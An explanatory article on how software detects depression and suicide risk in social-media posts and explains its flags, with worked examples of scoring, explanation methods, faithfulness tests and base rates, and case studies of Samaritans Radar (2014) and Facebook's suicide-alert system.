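# Explainable detection of mental distress in social-media posts: the evidence and the risks

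## How software reads distress in posts and what it can offer as an explanation

A mental-health detector is a program that assigns a label or score, such as "depressed" or "at risk of suicide", to a social-media post or its author based on the text. An output that prompts someone to look or act is called a flag. Research on detectors grew rapidly from 2013. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from the first six years, of which 37 dealt with depression, 22 dealt with suicidality, and 30 used Twitter data. The scale has grown since then. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) describes applying its method to 469,692 Reddit posts and proposes it for triage, leaving clinical assessment to clinicians.

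A label alone gives a moderator or nurse little to work with, so researchers increasingly want the detector to explain the label too. The kind of explanation it can give, and how far people should trust that explanation, depend on how the detector produces the label.

### From post to flag

Suppose that a student writes this on a public forum (the student and the post are invented):

> Awake till four again. My guitar hasn't left its case since March and I've dropped out of the climbing club. My sister can't sleep either, she cries most nights.

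To build a detector, developers collect posts from a platform, often discarding accounts with too little activity, and label each post or author as depressed or not depressed. In training, an algorithm adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as closely as they can. The finished detector gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone picks a threshold, say 0.60, and every post that scores above it is labeled "depressed". That label becomes a flag if a platform, school or clinic has arranged for a person to respond to it.

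A score of 0.65 indicates how closely the post resembles training posts labelled "depressed". It does not mean that the student has a 65 per cent chance of being ill. Setting the threshold is a policy choice, because lowering it finds more people who need help but also bothers more people who do not.

Detectors differ mainly in how they turn text into a score, and the oldest method counts words. Hameed, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-driven depression detection from social media using natural language processing*, describe a common refinement called TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words:

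TF-IDF = (occurrences of the word in the post ÷ words in the post) × log(number of posts ÷ number of posts containing the word)

The student's post has 29 words. If "cries" appears in 100 posts out of 10,000, its value is 1/29 × log₁₀(100), or about 0.069. "My" occurs twice, but if half of all posts contain it, its value is only about 0.021. A linear model multiplies each word's value by a learned weight and adds up the results. With plain word counts instead of these values, and made-up weights, the sum might start at −2.0, gain 0.9 for "awake", 0.8 for "sleep" and 1.2 for "cries", and lose 0.3 for "guitar". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), converts the total of 0.6 to a score of 0.65, which is above the threshold.

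Anyone can check that sum and see its flaws. "Sleep" and "cries" count toward the poster's score even though they come from the sentence about the sister. "Guitar" lowers the score because people who post about guitars in the imagined training data are mostly content, but a word count can't capture the fact that this guitar stays in its case.

A fine-tuned language model handles such phrases better. Developers start with a network like BERT, already trained on a large body of text to capture the patterns of English, and train it further on labelled posts. The network represents each word together with its neighbours, so a neglected guitar and a beloved one can lead to different scores. These scores are harder to explain, because each depends on more than a hundred million parameters rather than a list of weights that a person could usefully read.

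Large language models can be prompted to classify posts without using labelled examples. The model receives an instruction and the post, then returns a label. Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, compared several ways of prompting: asking for a severity label outright, asking for step-by-step reasoning followed by a label, and asking for a list of symptoms that a fixed counting rule then converts into a label. A model asked for a label outright still applies a threshold, but one inside the model that nobody set. Asked this way, Chen's three models rated between 47 and 77 per cent of posts as more severe than the datasets' labels did.

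In Chancellor and De Choudhury's review, 47 studies made predictions about a person, while 25 made them about posts and then inferred the state of the account's owner. That inference is less reliable than it looks, because errors accumulate across posts. If a detector wrongly labels one harmless post in a hundred, and a platform flags any user with at least one labelled post, a healthy user with 200 posts would have an 87 per cent chance of being flagged, assuming the errors are independent. A detector that works from the whole posting history can do better because it can use dates and repetition, but its builders have to decide how many sad posts are enough to classify someone as depressed.

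### What a clinician would still need to ask

Psychiatrists in the United States and many researchers elsewhere define a major depressive episode by DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association. SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Major Depressive Episode/Disorder Comparison* (2016), a table from the US federal mental-health agency, sets out the criteria. The person must have at least five of nine symptoms: depressed mood; loss of interest or pleasure; a marked change in weight or appetite; disturbed sleep; agitation or slowness that other people can observe; fatigue; feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt; trouble concentrating or deciding; and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. At least one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must be new or clearly worse, last at least two weeks, and cause significant distress or impairment.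 A clinician must also rule out a history of mania, and rule out drugs, medication and physical illness as the cause.

The student's post describes disturbed sleep and, on a generous reading, loss of interest. "Since March" applies to the guitar but not to the sleeplessness, and "again" could mean the second night or the fortieth. The post doesn't indicate whether the student still attends classes. The student could also have injured a wrist in March and taken a job in a bar that closes at three, which would explain the guitar, the climbing and the late nights. A clinician would learn this by asking two questions, which a detector working from one post cannot do.

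The gap affects how builders can use the criteria. Chen tried a strict rule that a post needed seven symptoms to count as severe, and it missed every severe post in two Reddit datasets. An interviewer goes through every symptom, whereas someone writing a post mentions the few that are on their mind.

Two questionnaires link the manual to the datasets. One, the PHQ-9, has an item for each of the nine DSM symptoms. Patients rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set the lower limits of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20. They added a question about how difficult the problems have made work, home life and getting along with people. They still expected a clinician to rule out physical causes, normal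 bereavement and past mania before making a diagnosis.

BDI-II, the second edition of the Beck Depression Inventory, has 21 items, also scored 0 to 3, and covers topics such as pessimism and guilt in more detail. *Childhood trauma and treatment outcomes in short-term psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy* gives the standard bands as minimal up to 13, mild from 14, moderate from 20 and severe from 29. Researchers who work on detectors often encounter the inventory through eRisk, a series of shared tasks in which teams try to reconstruct Reddit users' BDI-II answers from their posts. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) reports different bands for eRisk, with minimal up to 9, mild from 10, moderate from 19 and severe from 30. A total of 12 therefore counts as mild depression in eRisk but as minimal under the standard bands.

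Many datasets lack even a questionnaire score and rely on proxy labels, which stand in for a diagnosis. Among the 75 studies in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review, 25 treated membership of a community or a similar affiliation as a sign of illness, 17 used statements such as "I was diagnosed with", and 14 gave questionnaires to consenting participants. In 27, human readers judged the material. Only one study took its labels from diagnostic codes in health records. Many studies combined two methods, but 33 accepted their first proxy without checking it. A later meta-analysis, *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning* (Phiri, Makowa and colleagues, 2025), found similar reliance on what users declare about themselves. Of the 36 depression studies it pooled, 16 used a questionnaire or a diagnostic framework, and the other 20 relied on such declarations or gave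 no information.

The "healthy" examples are no better. Chancellor and De Choudhury counted 23 studies that drew control users at random and 22 that took people who had not mentioned a condition, though some of those people must have been depressed as well. A more serious problem is that the two groups come from different places. Many datasets would have counted the student's post about the wrist and the bar job as a positive example if it had appeared in a depression forum, and as a negative one if it had appeared in a guitar forum. A detector can score well on such data by picking up the forum's vocabulary, and may then fail on patients with a diagnosis.

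### Forms of explanation

The simplest explanation is a list of a linear model's coefficients, or weights. This is called a global explanation because it describes how the detector behaves on all posts. A moderator reviewing the student's post needs a local explanation, which covers a single output.

For detectors with no readable weights, researchers estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction after the detector has made it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of the post with random words missing, runs the detector on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results. The small model's weights are the explanation, but they only approximate the detector's behaviour around this one post and may be useless for the next. Hameed and colleagues applied LIME to 28 detectors, pairing each of seven text encodings with each of four learning algorithms,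 and found that the highlighted words often matched cues known from psychology.

SHAP (Shapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose we split the post into the student's own sentences and the sentence about the sister, and a fine-tuned detector gives an empty text 0.20, the student's sentences alone 0.40, the sentence about the sister alone 0.70, and the full post 0.80. The student's sentences add 0.20 if they come first and 0.10 if they come second, an average of 0.15. The sentence about the sister adds 0.50 or 0.40, an average of 0.45. The two shares sum to 0.60, the difference between the full post and the empty text. For 29 words there are more than 500 million subsets, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses shortcuts. Here the result would be useful because it shows that most of the score comes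 from a sentence about someone other than the student.

An evidence span is a passage the detector quotes from the post to support its label. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023), in *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, trained models to output the word "positive" followed by the relevant passages. They preferred copied text to free prose partly because it let them easily measure how much the model's spans overlapped with those that human annotators marked.

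A symptom checklist organises the spans by symptom. In Chen's version, a language model marks each PHQ-9 symptom as present, absent or unclear, and gives a quotation for each one present. A rule then sets the severity label from the number of symptoms present: minimal for none, mild for one or two, moderate for three or four, and severe for five or more. The student, with disturbed sleep and loss of interest, is labelled mild. If the model also mistakes the sister's crying for the student's depressed mood, the count rises to three and the label to moderate, but a reader can see from the checklist where the error occurred.

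The last form is the rationale, an explanation in free prose: "The author describes insomnia and has withdrawn from activities they used to enjoy, which is consistent with depression." Language models produce such sentences easily, but this one contains a small invention, since the student never wrote of having enjoyed the climbing club. Researchers have measured larger faults in other rationales.

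People ask for explanations so they can act on them. A developer who learns that the score came from the sister's sentence can repair the detector. A moderator or clinician can compare the quoted words with the post and overrule the flag. The student, the only person in the story who knows about the wrist, can contest it. Bao and colleagues focus mainly on clinicians and argue that professionals must be able to interpret a prediction before they can use it in daily work. These uses require different kinds of explanation. The developer needs to know what influenced the score, while accurate quotations can help the moderator a good deal even if the detector's workings remain obscure.

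### Four questions to put to an explanation

An explanation is grounded if the text it quotes appears in the post, which a computer can check. Manduru and Domeniconi standardise capital letters, quotation marks and spaces, then keep a span only if it occurs in the post as one unbroken string. If a post contains "She cries most nights", the quotation "I cry most nights" fails the check. A language model can make this kind of slip when it paraphrases while claiming to quote. Terms vary between papers, and Chen calls an extraction "faithful" when its quotations appear word for word, which is what "grounded" means here.

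An explanation should identify symptoms of the person who wrote the post. Groundedness cannot establish this, because "she cries most nights" is in the post but describes the writer's sister. The standard is expert agreement, which is how closely the spans and symptoms in the explanation match those clinicians would name. Manduru and Domeniconi instructed their model to extract only first-person statements, but it still attributed agitation to a user who was describing other people. They added a second check, in which the model judges whether the collected spans describe the user's own state. They also left an item blank when no span remained after the first stage. This matters because a user who never mentions appetite has not reported a normal one.

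*EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets more detailed conditions for evidence in transcripts of interviews and other dialogues about depression. A statement counts only if it concerns the participant, applies to the period the questionnaire covers, addresses the symptom in question, and is not taken back later. By that standard, the transcripts lacked sufficient evidence for 82.8 per cent of 2,744 participant-symptom pairs. Models often matched the clinical score anyway, but between 69.2 and 96.9 per cent of those matching predictions, depending on the model and the prompt, lacked sufficient support in the text.

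Those percentages should be read with caution because a panel of language models supplied most of the evidence judgements, the test of predictions covered only 87 pairings, and the share with sufficient evidence ranged from 1.9 per cent in one collection of interviews to 74.1 per cent in another. Still, a correct label does not imply that the text supports it. Single posts probably provide sufficient evidence less often than interviews do, because no interviewer asks about the missing symptoms.

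An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the output depended on, and plausible if readers find it convincing. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss what influenced the output. The common test of faithfulness is to delete words and run the model again. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) separately tests whether the highest-ranked words are enough to reproduce the prediction and whether the explanation includes all the words that matter.

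The rationale about insomnia and abandoned activities is plausible, since its evidence is in the post and a clinician might well choose the same sentences. But it is not faithful when tested with the scores from the SHAP example. Removing those sentences lowers the score only from 0.80 to 0.70, and the post stays flagged, while removing the sister's sentence lowers it to 0.40 and clears the flag. Some designs make this outcome more likely. In one of the arrangements that Bao and colleagues tried, one model classifies the post and a different model then extracts the explanation, so nothing ties the explanation to what influenced the classifier.

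In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a deletion test on six language models, several of them small, using 150 questions from a medical exam. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3 per cent of removals changed the answer. Removing a symptom changed it in 19.2 per cent of cases, the lowest rate of any category they report.

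The result may understate how many of the clues the model used. If a case contains two clues and either is enough to reach the answer, removing one changes nothing, so the test counts both as unused even though the model may have used both. That could also help explain why correct answers did worse on this measure than wrong ones (0.21 against 0.40), since easy questions tend to contain more clues than needed. Still, the test shows that readers cannot assume the answer depended on a cited symptom. Other tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and the thesis on varied explanations treats validating them as an open problem.

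Clinical validity is the match between a detector's output and a diagnosis or validated assessment of the same person, so analysing the text alone cannot establish it. Suppose the developer repairs the detector so that it ignores the mention of the sister and relies on the late nights and neglected hobbies. It quotes them accurately, a clinician agrees that they could be symptoms, and deleting them removes the flag. The flag is still wrong, because the student works late in a bar and has dropped the hobbies because of a sore wrist. Another student could write the identical post while severely depressed, and the unrepaired detector would label that student correctly because of the mention of the sister.

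### Base rates and the usual scores

Clinical validity also depends on which users are screened. For example, a detector might screen 10,000 users, of whom 5 per cent are depressed, with a sensitivity of 80 per cent (it flags 80 per cent of the depressed users) and a specificity of 90 per cent (it leaves 90 per cent of the others unflagged).

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
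| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 400 out of 1,350, or about 30 per cent. About seven in ten flags are therefore false, even though the detector classifies 89.5 per cent of all users correctly. A program that never flagged anybody would classify 95 per cent correctly. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are nineteen healthy users for every depressed one. The same detector would have a positive predictive value of 89 per cent if half of the users were depressed, as in a dataset with equal classes, and about 7 per cent if 1 per cent were.

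Research papers more often report F1, AUC or kappa. F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, so it also depends on the base rate. The detector above has an F1 of 0.84 on the balanced dataset and 0.43 among the 10,000 users. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for full agreement. A weighted version, for ordered labels such as mild and severe, penalises large errors more than small ones.

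None of these scores shows that a detector has identified symptoms. One of Chen's datasets relabels posts from an earlier collection about stress. A model that used only the earlier collection's background fields, and nothing computed from the post's text, reached a weighted kappa of 0.333. All three language models scored lower when they were given the text and asked directly for a label.

PHQ-9 also has the base-rate problem. Kroenke and colleagues compared the questionnaire with interviews of 580 patients and obtained an AUC of 0.95. Yet because only 7 per cent of those patients had major depression, the positive predictive value ranged from 31 per cent at a cut-off of 9 to 51 per cent at a cut-off of 15. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 100 studies and found that sensitivity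 and specificity were both 85 per cent at the standard cut-off of 10, judged against interviews designed for clinicians. At those rates, 23 per cent of positive results among the 10,000 users in the table would be correct, slightly fewer than with the imaginary detector. Screening programmes tolerate such figures because a clinician then assesses whether each person who screens positive meets the criteria for major depression.

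## Samaritans Radar: alerts about friends' tweets, 2014

Samaritans Radar was an app that flagged tweets to people who followed the author on Twitter, with no clinician checking the flags. Samaritans, a British charity best known for its suicide-prevention helpline, launched the app on 29 October 2014. It suspended the app on 7 November, after nine days of protest, and apologised on 14 November.

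### How the alerts worked

Users signed up in two steps on a website. The app, which the digital agency Jam built for the charity, then scanned the public tweets of everyone the subscriber followed. When a tweet contained a word or phrase from a set list, the subscriber got an email. The person who wrote the tweet was not told about the scanning or the alert. Subscribers had more privacy. In its launch press release, Samaritans (2014) promised that alerts would go only to the subscriber's email address and that the app would not post to Twitter on their behalf.

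BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* lists five of the phrases that triggered alerts: "depressed", "hate myself", "help me", "tired of being alone" and "need someone to talk to". Digiday (2014), a marketing trade publication, adds "nobody cares about me" and "I can't cope". The list drew on research described in Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014), which used text mining and machine learning to identify the language of suicidal thoughts on Twitter. A commuter could use one of the reported phrases without being distressed, as in "Third cancelled train today, help me", while the invented student of the previous section, awake until four with a guitar still in its case, used none of them.

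In *Trying out Samaritans Radar*, the blogger celesteh described the alerts that came after signing up. One email arrived about 20 minutes after the tweet and another after seven. Each said that someone the subscriber followed might be having a tough time, and linked to a page showing the tweet and the question "Are you worried about this Tweet?" Subscribers who answered yes were advised to see whether the tweet was out of character, send a gentle message, perhaps involve a mutual friend, and pass on the helpline number. The app didn't ask how the subscriber knew the author, so a manager who received an alert about a member of staff would have got the same advice as a close friend.

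By 2 November the app had 3,000 subscribers and was tracking a reported 1.64 million accounts, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). That is nearly 550 accounts per subscriber, so fewer than one in 500 of the people whose tweets the app scanned can have signed up for it.

### A second chance to see a tweet

Samaritans built the app because people were tweeting about suicide and getting no reply. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, a later case study, reports that the charity knew of some who had gone on to kill themselves. Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, gave a milder example, which Manchester Digital's *Samaritans app monitors Twitter feeds for suicide warnings* reproduces from the BBC. If a friend posted something in the early hours and other messages had buried it by the time you were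 on your way to work, Radar would show it to you again.

The press release also cited a 2013 study that found an association between rates of at-risk tweets and suicide rates. The association gives some reason to think that these tweets reflect suicide risk in aggregate, but it is weak evidence that the person who wrote a particular tweet is in danger and no evidence that emailing a follower would help.

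On privacy, the charity argued that the tweets were public and that the subscriber "would have sight of the information anyway", as its communications director told The Guardian (*Samaritans Radar*, 2014). It also believed that people who signed up for alerts "genuinely care" about their Twitter friends (The Week, *Samaritans Radar*). The app had some support within the charity sector. Antonia Bance, who worked for a domestic-violence charity, told the Guardian that many charities would have been more cautious for fear of criticism, and that Samaritans deserved praise for putting its mission first.

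The charity said it had spent more than a year developing the app and had tested it with several groups, including young people with mental-health problems. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, had reservations about the testing, which it set out in a letter to the charity. The data-protection specialist Jon Baines obtained the letter and published it in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). The ICO noted that most of the testers had some connection to the project and that many were keen to see it succeed. Such testers are unlikely to ask what a hostile follower would do with the alerts.

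### Followers who are not friends

Baines (2014), in *Samaritans Radar*, quoted a former Samaritans volunteer who asked on the app's first day how many Twitter users know all their followers, and what would happen if one of those followers was a stalker. Twitter users can block a follower, but they don't choose who follows them in the first place. In the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, the technology writer Adrian Short (2014) also argued, at more length, that the app could be misused. He said it would help bullies to step up their abuse when their targets were at their lowest, and that even well-meaning followers might intervene badly. Short addressed the petition to Twitter, which could cut off the app's access to its data, and it gathered 1,253 supporters.

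celesteh, who defended the app in part, replied that a bully with a target list was probably already reading the tweets, and that Radar merely automated the job. This is true of an obsessive stalker with one victim. But the charity's whole argument was that followers miss things, and hostile followers miss things too. If the app was useful to a friend who had slept through a tweet at 3 a.m., it was useful to a bully who had slept through it as well. Samaritans could not easily claim both that the alerts revealed nothing new and that they might save lives.

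Nobody seems to have documented a case of a bully using Radar in the nine days it ran, and the ICO wrote that it understood there had been no complaints of anyone suffering damage and distress. But any victims would have had trouble complaining, since they could not know that Radar had sent an alert about them.

There is better evidence of another harm, which could occur without any bullying or alerts. Some people with mental illness stopped speaking openly on Twitter. How We Get To Next's *Why an App Monitoring Your Distress on Twitter Does More Harm* reports that some had locked their accounts or left Twitter altogether, and Short wrote that many people using the app's hashtag said they were censoring themselves or withdrawing, or would do so. These are people's own statements during an angry campaign, and nobody counted them or checked how many people came back. Still, Samaritans' later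 account of the closure lists self-censorship, along with consent and bullying, among the concerns that led to the suspension.

Radar picked out tweets and emailed them to someone. People who had posted in public would feel exposed by this because few people saw many of their tweets. Bernal (2014), in *Samaritans Radar*, cited an analysis from the end of 2013 in which 60 per cent of active accounts had fewer than 100 followers. Only some of those followers were online at any given moment. A reply that began with another user's name appeared only in the timelines of people who followed both parties. Bernal, a lecturer in internet law, compared such exchanges to a quiet conversation in a pub, which other people can overhear but mostly don't.

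The opt-outs Samaritans offered made matters worse. Ferns first suggested that people who objected could make their accounts private, which would have cut them off from strangers who might support them. The charity then let individuals ask to join a "whitelist" it had created for organisations whose tweets often contained the trigger phrases. People had to know about the app to do this, and Bernal pointed out that anyone with bad experiences of mental-health services would hesitate to put their name on another list.

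Practical Ethics' *Twitter, Apps, and Depression* (2014), a post on an Oxford philosophy blog, found the privacy objection unconvincing, since a worried friend could watch someone's tweets without an app and without telling them. Its author worried instead that if Radar became common, a depressed person who received a message asking how they were could attribute it to an algorithm and take it as further proof that nobody cared, even if the friend had never heard of Radar. The author admitted that this was speculation. A reader objected that people always find such reasons for not approaching someone who may be suicidal, and that staying silent does more harm. Both may be right, since asking could be better than silence even if the app makes the friend's concern harder to believe.

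### Who was responsible for the data?

The legal dispute was mainly about whether the charity was a "data controller" under the Data Protection Act 1998, which Parliament has since replaced (a later section covers the present rules). The Act defined a data controller as whoever decided why and how personal data was processed, and it placed most of the legal duties on the controller. On 4 November the charity said it was neither the controller nor a processor of the information passing through the app. It added that if it was a controller, exemptions were likely to apply because "vital interests" were at stake.

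Baines answered the next day in *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2014). Earlier that year the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled that Google was the controller of the personal data in its search results, even though other people had written the pages. Radar likewise collected what others had written, stored it and passed it on in a new form. Baines also argued that Samaritans could not run a whitelist if it had no role in the processing. The vital interests condition covered matters of life and death in which the controller could not reasonably get consent, such as a hospital treating someone after a road accident, but Samaritans could have asked people whether they wanted to be watched.

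After the suspension, Samaritans still maintained that it was not a data controller, but told one person who had asked for their data that it would "voluntarily take on the obligations" of one. Baines published the reply in *The voluntary data controller* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2014).

In a letter dated 19 December 2014, the ICO rejected the charity's position on each main point. It concluded that the app processed personal data, because it stored account identifiers that anyone could easily link to real people and singled those people out for different treatment. It also concluded that Samaritans was a controller, because the charity had decided what the app was for and how it would work, and that some of the flagged tweets very probably contained information about mental health, which the Act protected more strictly.

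The charity had argued that people gave up this protection by tweeting in public. The ICO replied that an email from Samaritans "carries a lot of weight", so people would read a tweet differently when it came with one, and that some of those who wrote the tweets were not in distress. EDRi's *Samaritans RADAR monitors tweets* (2014), from a European digital-rights group, had already argued that the inference that someone is in distress could itself count as new personal data about them, which was of doubtful accuracy and had been created without their consent.

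In its letter, the ICO concluded that the app "was unlikely to be compliant with the Data Protection Act" and had risked causing distress. It imposed no penalty, but recommended that the charity publish a privacy impact assessment before trying anything similar. This was a regulator's opinion on an app that had already been withdrawn, and no court tested it. At least one detail was open to challenge, because the ICO listed a running count of flags against each account among the stored data, but Ferns had said in October that the count was left over from an earlier stage of the design. The finding on who was the controller didn't depend on that detail. Samaritans closed the app permanently on 10 March 2015 and deleted the data.

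### What an explanation would have changed

Radar gave its subscribers much of what researchers now ask of an explanation. The evidence was grounded because subscribers saw the tweet itself. If the email had also printed the matched phrase, the explanation would have been faithful too, because that phrase triggered the alert.

The alerts did not tell the subscriber whether a tweet's words described its author's state of mind. The charity conceded that the app was not yet good at recognising sarcasm and jokes. For The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014), a journalist deliberately set it off with a joke. Conboy Hill Fiction's *Samaritans Radar* (2014) describes signing up to see whether subscribers could filter out professional discussions of suicide or novelists publicising their books, and finding no filters. Song lyrics were another likely source of false alarms.

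The press reported that only 4 per cent of alerts were genuine, and the ICO repeated the figure as a reason to doubt that the processing was fair. The figure probably comes from the first day. According to a reader's comment under Baines's post, a media report said that 10 of the 258 accounts flagged that day were genuine. It is unclear who decided which were genuine. These may have been the alerts to which subscribers had answered "yes, I am worried", which would also explain why the total is so small for an app that was scanning hundreds of thousands of accounts for phrases as ordinary as "help me". If so, the 4 per cent measures how often followers worried, and the share of authors who were actually suicidal could be lower or higher.

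Showing the tweet helped with these errors. A friend who recognised the lyric could click "no" and ignore the alert. D&AD's *Samaritans Radar*, an entry on the website of a design and advertising awards body, says that the app used the answers to improve. But the tweet's author, who was best placed to say that it was a joke, never saw the alert.

Improving the explanation would not have resolved the objection about hostile followers, and might have strengthened it. Suppose a modern detector had replaced the phrase list and sent the student's followers a checklist of symptoms, such as disturbed sleep and loss of interest, each supported by an accurate quotation. This would have given a friend a better idea of what to ask, but it would also have told a bully that the student was awake and alone at four in the morning and had given up the things that used to fill the day. Greater accuracy would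 also have made the alerts more useful to a bully, who gains little from an app that is wrong 96 times in 100.

The critics wanted to change who received the alerts and who made that decision. Short, Baines and Bernal all argued that the app should scan only people who had agreed to it. Bernal thought even this was imperfect, because people change their minds about who may watch them, and having to say "stop" can itself be a burden. *Multi-task learning to detect suicide ideation and mental disorders*, a later paper, describes Radar as a failure to protect privacy and proposes running its own detector on a support platform for consenting users. Trained moderators would handle the milder cases and mental-health professionals the severe ones. A platform can also send alerts to its own staff, as Facebook later did.

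Twitter already had a procedure of this kind when Radar launched, and Samaritans described it in the same press release. If a user reported that someone seemed suicidal, Twitter's safety team checked the report. If the team thought the report was accurate, it sent the charity's details to both the user who made it and the person it was about.

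## Facebook: suicide alerts and a leaked advertising document

Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook began testing a suicide-risk detector on American users in March 2017 and started extending it to other countries that November. The detector sends its flags to Facebook's own reviewers, who can offer the author help or ask the emergency services to visit, whereas Samaritans Radar emailed its flags to an author's followers. In May 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked document that described for an advertiser how Facebook could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. The two projects seem to have been separate, but both inferred distress from what people posted.

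### From a post to a score

*Ethics and artificial intelligence*, a paper by Facebook staff (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), divides the company's work on suicide into four stages. Facebook first studied the problem, then relied on users to report worrying posts. It later used software to rank those reports, and finally to look for posts that nobody had reported.

Facebook (2018) explained how the detector worked in an article for engineers. The team began with a list of phrases, as Samaritans had, and had the same problem, because people also write that they want to kill themselves when they have too much homework. The team then trained a detector on posts that users had reported, using the reviewers' decisions as labels. These are proxy labels, since they record a reviewer's opinion of the post.

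Card (2018) reports in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that the choice of negative examples mattered a good deal. Early versions learned to separate suicidal posts from everything else on Facebook, and flagged too many harmless posts to be useful. Few ordinary posts contain "kill" or "goodbye", so a detector can rule most of them out by those words alone. Results improved when the team used reported posts that reviewers had judged harmless as negative examples. Many of these contained the same words as the serious cases, so the detector had to rely on context to tell the two groups apart.

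The first text model was linear, like the word-count example earlier, but it weighted chunks of text of varying length instead of single words. Facebook trained one such model on posts and another on their comments, since friends who write "Are you OK?" have probably taken the post seriously. A random forest, an algorithm that averages the results of many decision trees, combined the two scores with the time of day, the day of the week and the type of post. If the final score was high enough, Facebook sent the post to a reviewer.

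Engineers later added neural networks, including one that rated each comment separately. They trained it on comments from posts that reviewers had escalated for a possible in-person visit, where friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are" rather than "I'm here for you". The random forest received summaries of these ratings, including the mean, median and maximum. Suppose five comments score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The mean is 0.32 and the median is 0.2, both low, but the maximum still reflects the one comment from a frightened friend.

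In the most effective version, text accounted for 80 per cent of the total importance of the model's inputs, and circumstances such as the number of reactions accounted for the rest. Facebook ran a mix of models to maximise recall (also called sensitivity).

If the student with the neglected guitar had posted on Facebook at four on a Sunday morning, the hour could have raised the score, whether the student was lying awake in despair or had just come home from a shift at the bar. The detector also uses comments. Alarmed replies from friends give it strong evidence, but an isolated person's post may attract no comments, so the detector may be weakest for people who have nobody else to notice them.

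### The reviewer's few minutes

Reviewers follow the same procedure whether a friend or the detector flagged the post. They can dismiss the flag or have Facebook show the author helpline numbers and a suggestion to contact a friend. If they think the author is in imminent danger, Facebook may ask local authorities for a wellness check, a visit to find out whether someone is safe.

*Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) describes the tools Facebook built to speed this up. Software ranks the queue by urgency and helps reviewers find the contact details of the right emergency service. Reviewers can also see where in a video comments, reactions and reports increased, so they can find what alarmed people without watching the whole video. Rosen, Card and the engineers do not mention showing reviewers the score or the words that raised it.

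Rosen reports that cases marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as fast as other reports. The ranking probably helped, but reviewers would presumably have acted faster on the most serious cases anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the ranking caused.

Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) note in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* that Facebook has also not published the precise criteria reviewers use to decide whether a reported post is a real case.

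A reviewer with a few minutes needs to know whether the danger is immediate and how to reach the person. A list of depressive symptoms would help little with either. The student's lost sleep and abandoned hobbies might be useful to a doctor later, but they don't show whether the student intends to die tonight. A quotation that mentions a method or a time, or a comment from a friend who has lost contact, would be far more useful. Because the random forest uses separate scores for the post and the comments, Facebook could also tell reviewers which raised the total more, so they know where to read first.

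A reason such as "Posted at 4 a.m. on a Sunday" might be faithful to the model and still not help the reviewer. Reasons against the flag should get as much space as reasons for it, because the reviewer can dismiss a post much faster after learning that it quotes a song, or that its author replied ten minutes later from a friend's sofa. A police visit should also require stronger evidence than a help message, since an unnecessary message does its recipient very little harm.

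### Thousands of referrals, few results

Facebook's published figures mostly count contacts with the emergency services. Rosen reported that the detector's flags led to over 100 wellness checks in one month, and Card reported over 1,000 by September 2018. Within months the press was quoting about 3,500, and New Atlas' *Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns* credited all of them to the algorithm. The larger figure may include cases that users reported, since Card's number for the detector alone was much lower.

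*An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) reports that, in the United States, the detector found more than 80 per cent of the accounts that Facebook and Instagram escalated to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020. Meta, which now owns both platforms, made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). That total covers posts the company learned of by any route.

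So the detector does find posts that reviewers consider serious. It is harder to tell how many of them would otherwise have been missed, because the 80 per cent must include some that a friend would have reported later. The figures also omit the number of flags that reviewers dismissed, so nobody outside the company can calculate the positive predictive value even against the reviewers' judgement, let alone against a clinical assessment. The figures also don't show how many of the people visited were in danger, or what happened to them.

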